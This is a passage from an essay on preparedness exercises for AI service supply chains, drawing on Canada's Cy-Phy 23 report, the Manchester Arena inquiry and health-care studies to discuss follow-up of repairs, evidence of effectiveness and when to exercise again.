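The organisers should send out the repair list before the full report. They can do this within two weeks, while people still remember why each item matters, and take longer over the analysis.

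### What happened after Cy-Phy 23

A very large Canadian exercise produced sensible findings but no public list of repairs. Public Safety Canada's *Cyber-Physical Capstone Exercise After-Action Report* describes three days of online play after two years of preparation. In the scenario, supporters of a fictional country used a flaw in a popular operating system to attack Canadian infrastructure. About 150 organisations took part, but only 32 played victims of the attack. Another 32 monitored events and responded, and 86 observed.

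Players reported delays in sharing sensitive information, even between teams in the same organisation. *Major federal cybersecurity exercise found big problems with teamwork, communication, preparedness* (Reevely, 2024) adds that some players didn't know how to reach each other when their main channel failed. Jennifer Quaid, who runs a Canadian exchange for information about cyber threats and had a small role in the exercise, described people realising too late that their contacts were "all in my laptop".

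Public Safety Canada found "minimal interaction" between the players, despite working groups meant to bring them together, and concluded that they needed better communication channels and ways of engaging with each other. But the design of the exercise probably caused part of the problem. Each organisation wrote its own injects, and players couldn't see what was happening to the others unless they had scripted a link, which only a few did. The organisers had largely set up 32 exercises side by side, which new communication channels wouldn't have fixed. Public Safety Canada seems to recognise this elsewhere in the report, where it recommends a narrower scope and a strong shared scenario in place of so much tailoring.

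The published report encourages participants to "consider updating" their plans, but it doesn't assign any repair to a named organisation or set a deadline. Participants may have had detailed repair lists of their own, and some said they were using the exercise as a model for continuous improvement. Public Safety Canada kept their identities confidential, so the public can't tell what they fixed. The department could still have published anonymous totals, such as how many participants had tested a backup channel six months later.

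According to Reevely, the department's top official told the minister that the findings would inform two national strategies, and the department was preparing a kit for organisations to run smaller exercises themselves. The kit was a good response to the fatigue that some participants reported.

### Why repairs stall

A year before the Manchester bombing, the city's emergency services rehearsed a terrorist attack in an exercise called Winchester Accord. ITV News' *Arena Inquiry* (2021) reports that a police inspector refused to let ambulance and fire crews in, delaying them by 90 minutes. Both services had been expecting a call from the police, according to BBC News' *Manchester Arena attack*. On the night of the real attack, which killed 22 people, communication failed again, and fire crews took two hours to arrive.

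The Manchester Arena Inquiry heard evidence of several exercises in which similar things had gone wrong. It concluded that debriefs had sometimes failed to identify the necessary changes, and that organisations hadn't always fixed known faults. Greater Manchester Police later accepted that well-designed exercises could and should have exposed all its failings.

Joint repairs are especially likely to stall because the planning team returns to its normal work and nobody has the authority to press another company to act. The organisation that pays for a repair may also gain little from it. In the contact list example, the model provider has to change its software mainly for its customers' benefit, and its engineers have new products to finish.

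The inquiry gave each recommendation to a named body and then checked on progress. In June 2023 its chair held hearings on the recommendations he was monitoring. Organisations in a private exercise can do this on a small scale by meeting after 90 days to show each other their retest results. Any overdue repair should go to a senior manager who can pay for it or openly accept the risk.

### Do exercises improve performance?

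Many studies of exercises ask participants whether they feel better prepared. Confidence matters because a nervous duty manager may hesitate, but it is weak evidence that anyone will perform better. Observed skill in a later test is better evidence, and performance in a real emergency is better still. Most of the research comes from health care.

Reviews of that research are favourable but cautious. *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* (Mahdi, Jafri and colleagues, 2023) examined 29 studies and judged exercises an excellent way to improve disaster response, but called for more rigorous evaluation. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) found 15 relevant studies, ten of which evaluated a single exercise, and described the effect of exercises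 on real emergencies as an underdeveloped area of research.

Controlled studies suggest that training works, although they often test something other than a joint exercise. *Evaluating the effectiveness of disaster nursing programs based on Bloom’s taxonomy* (Lee and Kim, 2026) combined 18 studies, eight of them randomised, and found an average effect of 1.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 1.77). If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained participant did better than about 87% of the comparison group. That is a large effect, but 14 of the studies tested nursing students, and some programmes consisted mainly of lectures. Only two of the eight randomised trials had a low risk of bias. The effect was largest for practical skills, but Lee and Kim counted only one study that tested those skills separately.

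A smaller study in an Iranian hospital comes closer to isolating the value of an exercise. *Effective Educational Programs for Disaster Preparedness and Management* (Delbene, Mezini and colleagues, 2026) describes how 37 nurses attended eight hours of lectures, while another 37 attended the same lectures and a two-hour tabletop exercise about an earthquake. The second group scored higher on preparedness immediately afterwards and a month later, but some of the gain may have come from the two extra hours of training.

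Observers have also recorded improvements in what people do. In *Full-scale simulations to improve disaster preparedness in hospital pharmacies*, four Swiss hospital pharmacies each held two exercises at least four months apart. On average they completed 69% of the expected actions in the first and 84% in the second. The time they needed to assemble a crisis team fell from 23 minutes to 5. After the first exercise, three of the pharmacies wrote disaster plans and the fourth improved its existing one, so these repairs may have helped as much as the practice. Comparing four pharmacies with their own earlier results can't separate the two effects, or rule out that staff had got used to being tested.

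The best evidence from a real emergency also comes from Manchester. In March 2017, two months before the bombing, health organisations held a tabletop exercise called Elsa and an operational one called Socrates. Both used a draft plan for distributing large numbers of casualties among hospitals. Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response*, surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to terrorist attacks that year, nearly all of them to the bombing. Thirty-six had taken part in a recent exercise and 50 had not.

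The researchers compared the two groups on 18 main measures and found a clear difference on only one. Staff who had taken part in an exercise felt better prepared by their personal training. The groups rated their own performance almost the same, at 4.06 and 3.94. Skryabina and colleagues call their findings "strong objective evidence" that exercises improved the response, which overstates what a survey of people's own opinions can show. Still, the survey may have missed a real benefit, because some staff who hadn't taken part worked beside colleagues who had and followed their lead, which would have narrowed the gap.

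Interviews with 21 of the responders give more specific evidence. One said the exercise had taught them to keep operating theatre space free for head injuries, and that they did so on the night. Others described fixing problems with blood supplies beforehand. The inquiry independently found that the draft distribution plan "worked well", but was concerned about how long patients waited to reach hospital.

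In the same attack, lessons from one set of exercises helped within two months, while a fault that another exercise had exposed a year earlier did similar damage again. One likely reason is that hospitals could make many of their repairs themselves, whereas the police, fire and ambulance services had to change how they worked together. If so, the most important repairs in an AI supply chain will be the hardest to make, because they also require organisations to change how they work together.

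The cybersecurity studies described earlier offer less evidence that exercises help. None of those on RéSISTeCC, AgentBnB or the European Central Bank's test measured whether participants later handled a real attack better.

### Four objections

A successful exercise may create false confidence. A company that passes an easy one may cancel its plans for a second supplier, for example. The danger is greatest when managers see a pass mark without a list of what the exercise didn't test. Quaid thinks an exercise in which everything goes smoothly must be "rigged". But practice can also make people more critical of their plans. In the Manchester survey, 86% of those who had exercised said the attack had exposed limitations in their plans, compared with 64% of the others, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

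Another complaint is that exercises keep producing the same findings. The Emergency Planning College's *UK Resilience Lessons Digest* (2023) analysed 456 lessons from 16 British exercises held between 2009 and 2021. Most fell into six themes, the most common being the format and flow of information (27%) and gaps in planning (24%). HSToday's *Bridging the Cyber-Physical Divide*, an article by two consultants on a series of exercises in Los Angeles, claims that every after-action report finds communication problems.

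Some of this repetition is harmless. The British exercises covered floods, pandemics, nuclear accidents and more, under many organisers, and almost any failure could fit a theme as broad as information flow. Repeated faults within the same organisation are much more worrying. The organisers can count how often these occur by keeping the reference number of each old finding. If a third of last year's repairs fail their retest, another full exercise would probably be a waste until somebody fixes those faults.

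The hardest objection to answer is that organisations would do more good by spending the money on spare capacity. *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems’ Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* puts US spending on health security since 2002 at well over $20 billion and reports that there is little systematic data for comparing programmes. Nobody can therefore cite a general result that favours exercises.

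The invented exercise shows that the answer depends on what an organisation needs. The hospital lost 198 full-service minutes. It would have lost 130 if the fallback had offered 100% of normal volume instead of 60%, and about 166 if the help desk had passed on the doctor's complaint at once, which would have started the fallback at 10:17. Extra capacity would have saved more minutes, but the fallback would still have started at 11:10, ten minutes after the emergency department's limit. The help desk's call would have met that limit with 43 minutes to spare and cost almost nothing. The hospital would have had trouble working this out without an exercise. But once it knows that a fallback is too small, it should buy capacity before it pays for another rehearsal.

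Finally, AI systems may change faster than anyone can repeat the exercises. If a provider updates its model every six weeks, an annual exercise can't keep track of how good the summaries are. The software supplier should test that itself after each update. Contacts, authority and handovers don't depend on the model version, so findings about them should stay valid for longer.

Even those results go out of date as people change jobs. Suppose a warning depends on five people, each with a 20% chance of changing jobs in a year. The chance that all five are still in place is about 76% after three months, 57% after six and 33% after a year.

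### When to exercise again

Chambers and colleagues found that organisers need more guidance on what should trigger an exercise. For an AI service, organisers should run one when a change could make an earlier result wrong, and they should choose the smallest test that would reveal the problem.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New version of the main or fallback model | Quality tests; a practice switch as well if the instructions or tools have changed |
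| New model provider or reseller | The dependency map and an alert drill, then a functional exercise |
| New cloud region, gateway or login system | The dependency map, then a failover test on practice systems |
| New duty managers, a merger or a reorganisation | An alert drill within a month |
| Much heavier use, or fewer staff for the manual fallback | A tabletop exercise on whether the impact tolerance is still achievable |
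| A real failure or a near miss | A debrief like the one after an exercise, then a retest of whatever failed |

A provider that changes cloud region should tell its customers beforehand, since they can't respond to a trigger they don't know about. Several small changes can add up to a large one without any of them setting off a trigger. People also forget what they practised. Delbene and colleagues describe an experiment with 60 nursing students in which a group trained on case studies performed significantly worse after a month, while a group trained with a game maintained its performance.

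For these reasons, organisations need a fixed calendar too. Skryabina and colleagues report that NHS England required hospitals to hold a communication exercise every six months, a tabletop exercise every year, and a live exercise and a command post exercise every three years. *Assessment of the effectiveness of hospital external disaster functional drills*, a pilot study from Saudi Arabia, recommends drills about twice a year. Little evidence seems to support any exact interval.

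A reasonable starting point for an AI supply chain is an alert drill every quarter, a tabletop exercise every year and a functional exercise every two years. Under the invented budget used earlier, the tabletop and functional exercises would cost the five organisations a combined £55,000 or so a year. If a trigger leads to a functional exercise, that exercise can replace the next scheduled one. The Los Angeles consultants also suggest five-minute drills at the start of a shift, in which staff ask what they would do if a particular system were down. A hospital ward could do this every week without outside participants.
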